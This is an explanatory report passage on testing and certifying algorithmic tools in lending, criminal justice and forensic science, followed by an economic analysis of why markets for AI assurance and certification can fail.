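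Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) summarises more than three years of work. The monitor found no sign that any single variable was acting as a proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. But its method couldn't check whether the model combined individually harmless variables into a proxy, which AI models can do. Differences in interest rates between groups were too small to meet the monitor's threshold for concern.

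Approval rates, however, were significantly lower for Black applicants than for white applicants, before adjusting for creditworthiness. Relman Colfax's second report, also called *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), made clear that this was not by itself a violation, but it did trigger a search for alternatives. The monitor found one that it thought would probably have been viable and reduced the gap. By then Upstart had updated its model, so the monitor recommended a method for future searches instead of that alternative.

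Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations, including a stricter benchmark of 0.90 in place of four-fifths. It rejected the monitor's proposal to treat an alternative model as accurate enough if its performance fell within the current model's range of uncertainty. Upstart insisted on measuring the difference between the two models directly, arguing that its investors and partner banks are very sensitive to accuracy.

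Upstart's method is better at showing whether an alternative model is less accurate, while the monitor's is meant to show whether the difference is likely to matter in practice. The monitor found an alternative that was almost indistinguishable from the current model at predicting defaults, although Upstart's investors also care about early repayment. It warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and that the lender's testing could become "window-dressing". But it accepted that a court might side with Upstart.

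The monitorship ended in March 2024 with this disagreement unresolved. Upstart proposed its own method of finding alternatives and said the method could bring substantial improvements, but acknowledged in its announcement of the final report that the monitor hadn't validated this. Because the agreement kept specific results secret, outsiders can't tell how large the approval gap was or whether it shrank. The monitorship did improve Upstart's testing, and other lenders could copy its published methods.

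### Disparate impact in late 2026

Upstart had a legal reason to cooperate, because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised the "effects test", or disparate impact, for nearly fifty years. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test and declared that the Act doesn't provide for disparate-impact claims. The Bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The change took effect on 21 July.

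Intentional discrimination remains illegal. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that disparate-impact claims also survive for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and under the laws of states such as New Jersey. A lender whose mortgage model has a ratio of 0.75 therefore still has good reason to look for an alternative. For a car-loan or credit-card model, the main remaining legal reasons to do so are state law and the possibility that a court will restore the federal test.

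Two fair-housing groups and two firms that test lending models have sued to overturn the rule. One of the firms, BLDS, worked on the Upstart monitorship. The firms have a financial interest, since lenders may buy less testing if the law no longer encourages it. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. It predicts appeals, probably as far as the Supreme Court, and says the effects test may well lose there.

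### Explanations for refused applicants

American law requires lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons in an adverse action notice. For a simple points-based score, the lender can list the items on which the applicant lost the most points. An AI model doesn't provide such a list, so lenders use software to estimate how much each input raised the predicted risk.

The earlier applicant had a predicted default risk of 9.1%, above the lender's 8% cut-off. If the average for approved borrowers is 5%, the software might attribute 1.9 points of the 4.1-point difference to high debt, 1.3 to a short credit history, 0.6 to recent loan applications and 0.3 to everything else. The notice would then give debt and credit history as the main reasons. Paying off enough debt to remove those 1.9 points would seem to lower the risk to 7.2%, but the model may treat debt differently for people with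 short credit histories. A validator can test this by changing the debt figure and running the model again.

Software may rank the reasons for a refusal differently if it compares the applicant with everyone who applied rather than only with those approved. The lender should therefore settle on a method in advance. It should also check that the reasons match the stage that caused the refusal, because on a platform like Upstart, a partner bank's minimum credit score can rule somebody out before the AI model makes a prediction.

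An applicant can use a notice to correct a wrong debt figure, but can't tell from it that the lender approves similar people from another group, because each applicant sees only their own decision.

### Models bought from vendors

A bank that buys a credit model may not get its code or training data. Even so, the Federal Reserve's guidance recommends that the bank understand the model's design, have it validated and compare its predictions with what happens to the bank's own borrowers.

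Small banks may have too few borrowers for that comparison. If a bank makes 500 loans and 20 borrowers default, the observed rate is 4%, but the true risk could be from about 2.6% to 6.1%. A model that predicted 4% could therefore be badly wrong without the bank noticing. Banks that use the same model could pool their results, as hospitals could. But when many lenders use the same model, one mistake by its vendor could lead them all to refuse the same people.

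In September 2026, American regulators asked for comments on proposed guidance for managing third-party suppliers and issued a statement on how community banks deal with their core software providers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). Meanwhile, a bank needs the same contractual rights as a hospital to see test results and receive advance notice of changes.

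### Language models in advice, claims and fraud work

Language models now help financial firms answer customers, summarise insurance claims and investigate suspicious payments. Auditors can test a tool that advises customers by asking it the same question many times while changing only a name, age or neighbourhood. This can reveal problems that an overall accuracy score might not show, such as the tool recommending a cheaper loan to one customer than to another with the same finances.

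The usual safeguard in insurance claims is to have a person approve every refusal. An adjuster who has to approve 200 refusals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, so an auditor should check how long reviews take and how often adjusters overrule the AI tool. The auditor could also slip in some files with known errors. In America, state regulators rather than federal bank regulators supervise most insurance. Their national association adopted a model bulletin in December 2023 under which insurers are expected to have a written programme for managing AI and to produce the records when an examiner asks.

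Fraud, like sepsis, is rare enough that most alerts may be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and a tool catches 80 of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 575 claims in total, of which only 14% are fraudulent, and 495 honest customers face a delay. If investigators look only at flagged claims, they won't find the 20 frauds the tool missed, and it will appear to have caught them all. The insurer also needs to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims.

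Fraudsters adapt, and the OCC warned in May 2026 that AI helps them work faster, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026). A fraud-detection tool that passed a test on last year's frauds may therefore miss many new ones.

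## Assuring tools used by courts, probation services and forensic laboratories

Criminal courts have no equivalent of a bank supervisor, so questioning the software falls mostly to judges and defence lawyers, who rarely have the training, time or data for it. The evidence they need depends on what the tool does:

| Use | Example | What an assessor has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scores for bail, sentencing and probation | A score for the chance of a new arrest within two years | Whether the predictions come true, who bears the errors, and whether decisions improve |
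| Forensic software | A program that compares a suspect's DNA with a mixture from a crime scene | How often it would implicate somebody whose DNA isn't there |
| Language-model tools | An assistant that finds precedents and drafts rulings | Whether the cited cases exist and support the point, and which cases it missed |

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is commercial software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Its analysis, *Machine Bias*, treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

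| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Missed, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS, Northpointe (now Equivant), disagreed about whether the tool was biased, though both had calculated correctly. ProPublica concluded that it was, because among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. Northpointe replied that a flag meant much the same for both groups, since about six in ten flagged people in each reoffended.

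Three quantities determine how many people a tool wrongly flags. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

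false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova published this relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 600 people. In group A, half reoffend. The tool correctly flags 195 of those 300 people and wrongly flags 130 of the 300 who don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is about 43%. In group B, 40% reoffend. The tool correctly flags 156 of those 240 people and wrongly flags 104 of the 360 who don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is about 29%.

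With different base rates, no tool can equalise all three measures unless it never flags anyone wrongly or flags nobody. A developer could lower group A's false positive rate to 29% while the tool still missed 35% of reoffenders, but its flags would then be right 69% of the time in group A and only 60% in group B. For flags to be right equally often in both groups at that false positive rate, the tool would have to miss 57% of group A's reoffenders.

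An assessor can calculate all these rates, but statistics can't determine whether it is worse to jail more people needlessly in one group or to miss more people who go on to harm somebody. A certifier that calls a risk score "fair" has made that political choice, perhaps without noticing. It would be better for a legislature or court service to choose the criterion in public before the test, and for the assessor's report to include the raw counts so that people who disagree can apply their own criterion.

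The base rates are questionable because they count arrests, not crimes. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour. A tool can then pass Northpointe's test by accurately predicting arrests, even if those arrests partly reflect where police patrol.

### Warnings in place of tests

Eric Loomis was one of the first defendants to challenge the use of COMPAS in a state's highest court. A Wisconsin judge who had seen his COMPAS risk score sentenced him to six years in prison, and Loomis argued that he couldn't contest the score because Northpointe, the tool's developer, kept the weights secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges could consider a COMPAS score as long as it wasn't the deciding factor, and that reports containing one had to carry written warnings.

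The warnings had to mention that the method was secret, that nobody had completed a validation on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about how the tool scored minority defendants. The court didn't order that validation. A judge who reads the warnings still can't tell whether to discount a score of 8 slightly or ignore it.

### Whether a score changes what judges do

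An accurate risk score may have no effect on decisions. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of whether the Public Safety Assessment affected judicial decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool uses a defendant's age and record to estimate the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime before trial. About 1,900 cases were randomly assigned to have the score either shown to the judge or withheld.

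Seeing the tool's assessment made little difference overall to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. Weak evidence suggested that it led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men rated as risky, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. It had little effect on racial differences. In a later analysis of the trial, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found that the tool's recommendations didn't make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following the tool alone would have made them worse.

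The trial covered only one county, and judges elsewhere may rely on scores more, so its findings may not hold across the country. But it measured the effect of giving judges the score, which an AUC does not. It also avoided a problem with court records, which can't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. A court that wants the same evidence has to withhold the score in a random share of cases, ideally before judges have got used to it.

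### What an inspectorate found in Dutch probation

Between January and October 2025, the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined the tools that probation staff use when they advise courts. It found basic errors in the main one, OxRec, which predicts whether somebody will reoffend within two years. The inspectorate's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* reports that the software had applied the prisoner formula to non-prisoners, and vice versa, since the service adopted it in 2018. The software also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the published 0.571.

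OxRec's developers built it on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but Dutch staff also used it on suspects and on people who had never been to prison. They defined 11 of its 13 variables differently, for example by counting voluntary work as a job. The AUC was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in a Dutch validation, which also found that the predicted risks were too high. The developers lowered everybody's score in the same way instead of retraining the model.

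The Dutch version lacked two variables, migration background and severe mental illness. The software gave every person 30.75% of the weight for having a migration background, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners. It treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, so people who had such an illness scored too low.

The inspectorate estimated that these faults together led OxRec to put about 21% of cases in the wrong risk category for general reoffending, with about 14% placed too low and 7% too high. For violent reoffending, about 6% were in the wrong category. The inspectorate calculated these figures from possible combinations of answers rather than real files, so the share of actual defendants affected could differ.

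OxRec's formula was public and fairly simple, yet the swap went uncorrected for seven years. Anyone could have found it by calculating one prisoner's score by hand and comparing it with the software's result. Publishing a model therefore doesn't remove the need to test the program that staff run.

A professor warned in 2020 that OxRec might lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service judged that the tool didn't discriminate and took no steps to measure or prevent discrimination. The inspectorate identified two variables, income and a neighbourhood score, as possible sources of indirect discrimination. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, the government said such distinctions can be justified under strict conditions.

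Probation officers could depart from the OxRec score if they gave reasons. But an internal podcast told them that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin, and their training didn't explain well enough when the score was unreliable.

The service corrected the swap in autumn 2025 and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026. Officers still estimate the risk, and a colleague checks their work. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), nobody can establish whether the errors changed any advice, let alone a sentence, because the human judgements can't be reconstructed. The service could avoid this in future by having officers record their own estimates before they see the score. An auditor could then count how often, and in which direction, officers changed their estimates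 after seeing it.

The inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk AI system that must comply with the AI Act from 2030. But *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses OxRec to examine where traditional statistics ends and AI begins. Even if the Act applies, OxRec's provider could assess the tool without an outside assessor, and the tool's register entry might not be public.

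### Validating DNA software

A swab from a gun may contain DNA from three or more people. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele calculate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the laboratory's data if the suspect contributed, divided by the probability if a stranger did instead. A ratio of 300,000 is strong evidence, but the odds that the suspect left the DNA also depend on the other evidence and on how many other people could have left it. If a million other people could equally well have left it and there was no other evidence, the odds would be 300,000 to 1,000,000, a probability of about 23%.

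To validate a program, a laboratory mixes DNA from known volunteers and tests the program on people who are in the mixture and people who aren't. It can also compare a mixture with simulated profiles of non-contributors. If the program's probabilities are right, the average likelihood ratio for non-contributors is 1, so no more than one in 1,000 of them should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. If far more than 100 out of 100,000 simulated profiles reach 1,000, the program overstates the evidence. The laboratory can't directly check a ratio of a billion this way, because it would need billions of comparisons.

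A test result also applies only to mixtures like those tested. In 2016, President Obama's council of scientific advisers concluded that the evidence supported these programs for mixtures of up to three people in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. It noted that the developers had done most of the studies. STRmix's developers and 31 laboratories responded in 2018 with results from 2,825 mixtures of three to six people. But in a 2021 draft review, NIST, the standards agency, said laboratories hadn't published enough data for outsiders to assess how reliable the methods were.

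Each laboratory has to validate the program on its own equipment, much as a hospital has to test a sepsis tool on its own patients. In a 2016 murder case in New York, TrueAllele's analysis didn't implicate the defendant, Nick Hillary, while STRmix's did. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the police laboratory hadn't done its own validation, and later acquitted Hillary.

### Access to source code

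Validation can miss a fault that affects only unusual samples. New York City's forensic laboratory used its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, until 2016, when a federal judge ordered it to show the defence the source code. The defence's expert found that the program sometimes discarded data, which the laboratory hadn't disclosed in its published account of the method. The laboratory defended the program's results, but the defence could hardly have known about the discarded data without seeing the code.

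Courts have disagreed about whether defendants may inspect the code of commercial programs. In 2015, a California appeals court refused a defendant access to TrueAllele's code on the ground that it was a trade secret. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the developer to let the defence's experts inspect the code under a protective order, which restricts what they may copy or disclose.

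Developers argue that competitors could steal leaked code and that reading it is a poor way to measure accuracy. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines, and an expert could study them for months without learning how often the program implicates innocent people. That is a good reason to test the program, but inspection is still useful because it can reveal a rule that affected this defendant's sample, while tests only measure the error rate on chosen samples. American companies routinely show source code to their rivals' experts under protective orders in patent disputes, and there seems to be little reason to give a defendant facing prison less access.

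### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Courts can also make the opposite mistake of asking for no evidence at all. In 1999 the British Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, which showed false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office prosecuted many of the subpostmasters who ran the branches.

Section 69 of a 1984 law required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. The Post Office told the Law Commission in 1995 that this was "somewhat onerous", according to Computer Weekly. After the repeal of section 69 took effect in 2000, courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless somebody produced evidence to the contrary. The Law Society Gazette puts the number of subpostmasters convicted between 1999 and 2015 at more than 900. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to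 justice in a digital age* gives more than 700, a figure that usually refers to the Post Office's own prosecutions.

To rebut the presumption that Horizon worked, a subpostmaster needed evidence of faults, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs. Courts therefore treated the lack of known faults as a sign that the system was reliable, when the people who knew about the faults hadn't disclosed them. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon was unreliable, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash the remaining convictions.

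The British government blames the scandal on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argued in a press release that a different presumption wouldn't stop people from misleading a court. That is partly right, since a dishonest prosecutor could have signed a false statement under section 69. But the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is missing. A defendant who can't get the error log is likely to be convicted under the presumption, whereas under the old rule prosecutors couldn't use a system's records unless they could show that it worked.

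The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on the presumption that computers work correctly. Probable Futures, an academic project, responded that developers and prosecutors should have to prove reliability. In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed restoring section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. They proposed a milder rule in March, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Under it, courts could accept computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but would otherwise have to be satisfied that it was reliable.

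The sponsors withdrew this amendment because the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, relayed the minister's own comparison with stricter countries, such as France, which requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany, which requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He also complained that changing the rules alone would leave the presumption in place.

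In May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that members worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case. Their worry is reasonable, because nearly every trial now involves text messages or phone records. But the March amendment would have addressed most of that concern, because it required proof only when someone raised a real dispute.

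### Proposed Federal Rule 707

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires expert witnesses in American federal courts to use reliable methods. If a DNA analyst testifies about a STRmix result, the judge can ask whether the program is valid for that kind of DNA mixture. There is a gap when AI output is presented without an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had identified the defendant as the perpetrator, which no rule directly prevents.

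Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's tests to such output. It went out for public comment in August 2025, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Most of those who commented on the wording thought "machine-generated" was too broad. A few commenters saw no problem yet for the rule to solve, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already using AI without experts, especially in criminal cases.

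The committee decided in May 2026 not to proceed for now, and its parent committee agreed in June. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a revised draft limited to artificial intelligence. The party offering the output would have to notify the other side and show that it:

- would help the judge or jury
- has enough facts or data behind it
- comes from reliable principles and methods
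- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

A court would ordinarily require an expert who could explain how the system had reliably produced the result, but in "exceptional circumstances" it could accept other proof. Some commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests as such proof, so an independent audit report might one day qualify. The report would have to cover the same version of the system and the same kind of data, and the auditor would have to appear in court so that the defence could cross-examine them.

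Lexvisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026) reported plans for a conference with technical experts on 15 October. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 couldn't take effect for more than three years.

The narrower wording also might not cover an American system like Horizon. The draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and an accounting system that adds up a branch's takings probably does none of these.

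### When the defendant did not choose the tool

A hospital can refuse to buy a sepsis tool it distrusts. In a criminal case, a police force or laboratory chooses the tool, a judge or jury relies on the result, and a false match harms the defendant. The defendant has no contract with the developer and can't demand a better product. An assurance report written only for the laboratory therefore leaves out the defendant, who has the strongest reason to look for mistakes.

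The laboratory could fix much of this when it buys the software. Its contract could entitle the defence in any later case to the validation data, the list of known faults, the version history and a working copy to test. For many disputes, a working copy is more useful than the source code. An expert who suspects that a program handles related people badly can test it on mixtures from known siblings. Courts would also have to pay for experts, because most defendants can't.

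The defence should be able to examine a tool's source code under a protective order when the result is important to the case and testing can't resolve the defence's doubts. If the developer refuses, the fairest outcome is for the prosecution to proceed without that evidence. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm which version of the software ran without revealing the code, but it couldn't show that the software's method was sound.

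Checking a risk score requires less access of this kind, because many scores are short formulas. The defendant should at least get the inputs, the weights and the local validation results. Loomis could check whether some of his answers were correct, but not how much each one affected his score.

### Legal research and drafting tools

Language-model tools for lawyers and judges produce text that somebody can check, which makes them easier to assure than tools that produce secret scores. But people in a hurry don't check the text. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had used AI to draft and that contained errors.

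Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested leading commercial research tools and found that they gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. The tests date from 2024 and the products now run on much better models, so these figures may no longer hold, but a court shouldn't assume that the problem has gone. Even if only one citation in 100 is wrong, about 18% of drafts with 20 citations will contain at least one wrong citation, assuming the errors are independent.

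An auditor has to check whether each cited case exists, whether it supports the point, and whether the draft omits precedents that go against it. Software can do the first check automatically, but a lawyer has to read the case to do the second. Omissions are the hardest errors to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. To measure them, experienced lawyers would have to list the relevant cases for each test question before anyone ran the tool.

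A draft can also influence the judge who reviews it. A court could test this as Imai and colleagues tested the bail score, by giving judges the same practice files with and without an AI draft and comparing their rulings. It could also plant a few errors in the drafts and count how many the judges catch.

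## Why a market for assurance can fail, and what would make it work

Few laws require an outsider to test a sepsis tool, a credit model or a court's drafting assistant on the people it will affect. Supporters of a market for assurance expect buyers to pay for such tests anyway. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) makes the optimistic case that audits and certificates narrow the gap between what sellers and buyers know, and that companies then improve because a public failure can hurt their reputation or cost them money.

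A market for assurance works only if buyers value safety, cannot judge it themselves, trust certificates, and will pay enough extra to cover the cost of making a product safe and proving it.

### Four premises

Hospitals have good reason to value safety, since their patients suffer when a tool fails. Banks and courts have weaker reasons, because much of the harm falls on people who are denied loans or sent to jail.

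Buyers struggle to judge quality, and this can cause a market to fail. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) imagines used cars worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners and 50% more to buyers, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,000. The same thing happens at every other price, so no cars are sold.

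Akerlof points out that guarantees, brand names and licences can all help. A guarantee helps less with a sepsis tool than with a car, because the hospital has to notice a failure before it can claim, and the tool's failures are harder to notice.

Buyers also misjudge how many products are poor. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 people online tasks such as judging loans and spotting skin cancer. For each decision, participants could rely on themselves or on one of ten AI systems, of which three, six or nine were bad. Those with no information overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and they learned little over 30 rounds.

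Showing accuracy scores helped participants avoid bad systems, even though a third of the bad ones had good scores. It clearly raised their earnings when three or six systems were bad, but not when nine were. Another group had enough information to identify a system that was right 90% of the time, yet handed over only 58% of decisions. Good information therefore doesn't guarantee good choices, though a hospital's purchasing committee may do better than these participants, who had little experience of the tasks.

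Buyers may also trust a certificate that they shouldn't. In the 2000s, TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared the seals with the results of SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for spam, spyware and scams. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that, in a sample of more than 500,000 sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Bad sites had more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe had revoked only two seals in ten years.

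TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor's tests didn't match TRUSTe's privacy rules exactly. Still, most visitors probably took the seal to mean that a site was safe. Edelman suggests that worthless seals can survive because some users are slow to learn that they are worthless, or never do, while the certifier benefits from the reputation of its early, better customers.

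Even buyers who trust a certificate may not pay for it. An audit that costs $300,000 might be worth $50,000 to each of twenty hospitals, but each would rather wait for another to buy it. Suppliers usually solve this by paying for the audit themselves and charging more for the product.

### A market with an imperfect test

Suppose 50 suppliers sell a safe sepsis tool that is worth 100 to a hospital and costs 70 to supply, and another 50 sell an unsafe tool that is worth 20 and costs 10. Hospitals that can't tell the tools apart will offer the average value, 60. At that price the safe suppliers leave. Hospitals then realise that only unsafe tools remain, and the price drops to 20.

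Now a laboratory offers a test for 15, payable whether or not the tool passes. Of safe tools, 95% pass. Hospitals know how accurate the test is, and they pay 20 for any tool without a certificate. A supplier whose safe tool fails the test withdraws it.

If the test catches 80% of unsafe tools, an unsafe supplier has a one-in-five chance of getting a certificate. If certified tools sold for 100, a certificate would add 80 to a tool's price, so an unsafe supplier would gain 16 on average by applying, which is more than the fee of 15. Some unsafe suppliers therefore apply, and this lowers the price of certified tools until applying is no longer profitable. That happens at a price of 95, where a certificate adds 75 and the average gain of 15 equals the fee. About 6% of certified tools are then unsafe, so about a third of the unsafe suppliers have applied. A safe supplier earns 25 on each certified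 tool and has a 95% chance of passing, so it makes 0.95 × 25 − 15 = 8.75 on average and stays in the market.

If the test catches only 50% of unsafe tools, every unsafe supplier applies and half of them pass. The average certified tool is worth about 72. Safe suppliers would make just over 2 on each sale, which doesn't cover the fee, so they leave. The certificate is then worthless, nobody pays for it, and the market is the same as it was before the test.

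| Unsafe tools caught | Unsafe suppliers who apply | Certified price | Safe supplier's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | All | 72 | −13, so it leaves |
| About 77% | About 90% | 86 | 0 |
| 80% | About a third | 95 | 9 |
| 82% or more | None | 100 | 13.5 |

With these numbers, a few percentage points of accuracy determine whether the market works. Surprisingly, a higher fee can also help safe suppliers. At 80% accuracy, raising the fee from 15 to 16 would deter all the unsafe suppliers and increase a safe supplier's profit from 8.75 to 12.5. *Imperfect Product Testing and Market Size* (1994) derives the same general result, that a slightly more expensive test can help good sellers. But a higher fee can't make the 50% test work, because any fee above about 2 drives safe suppliers away.

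Certification can also hurt good suppliers who aren't certified. A small company that couldn't afford the test would have to sell its safe tool for 20. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show that certification can reduce overall welfare in this way if it is costly or very inaccurate.

### How little a certifier may reveal

So far the laboratory has honestly reported everything it found, but a profit-maximising certifier may prefer to reveal less. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that a monopoly certifier may earn the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum.

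Suppose products cost nothing to make and are worth anything from $0 to $100. The certifier charges $50 and approves everything that isn't worthless. Buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, so every seller whose product has any value needs one. Certified products sell for their average value of $50, all of which goes to the certifier. Buyers learn almost nothing, because certification excludes only worthless products.

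This result assumes that sellers can't change their quality. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) notes that when they can, a certifier has to reveal some information to give them a reason to invest. AI suppliers can usually improve their products, so the extreme case is unlikely, but a bare "pass" may still be more common than it should be. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) find that pass/fail tests tend to dominate when sellers choose the test, and that a public planner could do better by raising the standard.

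In many AI markets, the supplier also doesn't know how well its tool will perform in a new setting, such as another hospital. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) models sellers who know only part of the truth. A monopoly certifier gets them to reveal what they know by offering certificates at different prices, because a seller's choice shows how confident it is. But the certifier does too little new testing, even when testing is free. If its cheaper certificates included an informative test, confident sellers would choose them, expecting to pass, and the certifier would have to charge those sellers less to keep them buying the more expensive ones. For a sepsis tool, the results of the missing tests would be the most useful part of certification.

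### Bribes and reputation

Certifiers can also lie. Strausz (2004) asks in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* when the fear of losing future business is enough to keep a certifier honest. Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100,000, inspections cost nothing, and the certifier charges $25,000, its most profitable fee. Half of sellers pay, so it earns $12,500 per seller on average. A false certificate could raise the price of a worthless product from $25,000 to $100,000, so its seller would pay a bribe of up to $75,000.

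That bribe equals the honest income from six sellers. If two certifiers charged the same fee and split the business, the bribe would equal the income from twelve. Honest certification therefore needs high fees and tends towards monopoly, but Lizzeri's result shows a separate drawback of monopoly.

In Strausz's model, customers learn how good a product is by using it, and they abandon a certifier after one false report. Hospitals using a sepsis tool may never learn how well it works, so reputation probably protects them less than the model implies. Certifiers can also cheat just to save work. According to Strausz, Germany had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle in 2002 because a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease.

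### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P certify how likely a borrower is to repay. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) explains how the market encouraged this. The seller of a security typically paid an agency only if the agency issued the rating. A seller that disliked a proposed rating could try another agency, and investors wouldn't hear about the rejected rating. A few large customers brought in most of the work, and twelve of them accounted for 80% of one sample of subprime mortgage deals. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006.

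In one model of credit ratings, some investors take ratings at face value. Agencies inflate ratings most in a boom, when there are more of these investors and less risk that a default will expose an inflated one. Two agencies can also be worse than one, because the seller gets a second chance at a good rating.

The same problem would arise in the sepsis market if laboratories charged their fee of 15 only when a supplier accepted a certificate. Unsafe suppliers would risk nothing by applying, so all of them would apply. With one laboratory that catches 80% of unsafe tools, certified tools would sell for 86, just above the 85 that safe suppliers need to stay in the market. If there were a second laboratory whose errors were independent of the first's, an unsafe supplier could try both, and its chance of getting a certificate would rise from 20% to 36%. The price would then fall to 79, and safe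 suppliers would leave.

Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. This result differs from Bolton and colleagues' mainly because Lizzeri assumes that certifiers keep to the disclosure rule they have announced and that buyers draw the right conclusion when a certificate is missing. Hospitals buying their first AI tools are probably more like Bolton and colleagues' trusting investors than Lizzeri's buyers.

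Evidence from credit ratings is mixed on whether buyers should pay instead. S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P's ratings then rose to match those of Moody's, which already charged issuers, but only where S&P had the most to gain or the borrower was weaker. However, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers. Both findings can be true if the earlier ratings were too harsh.

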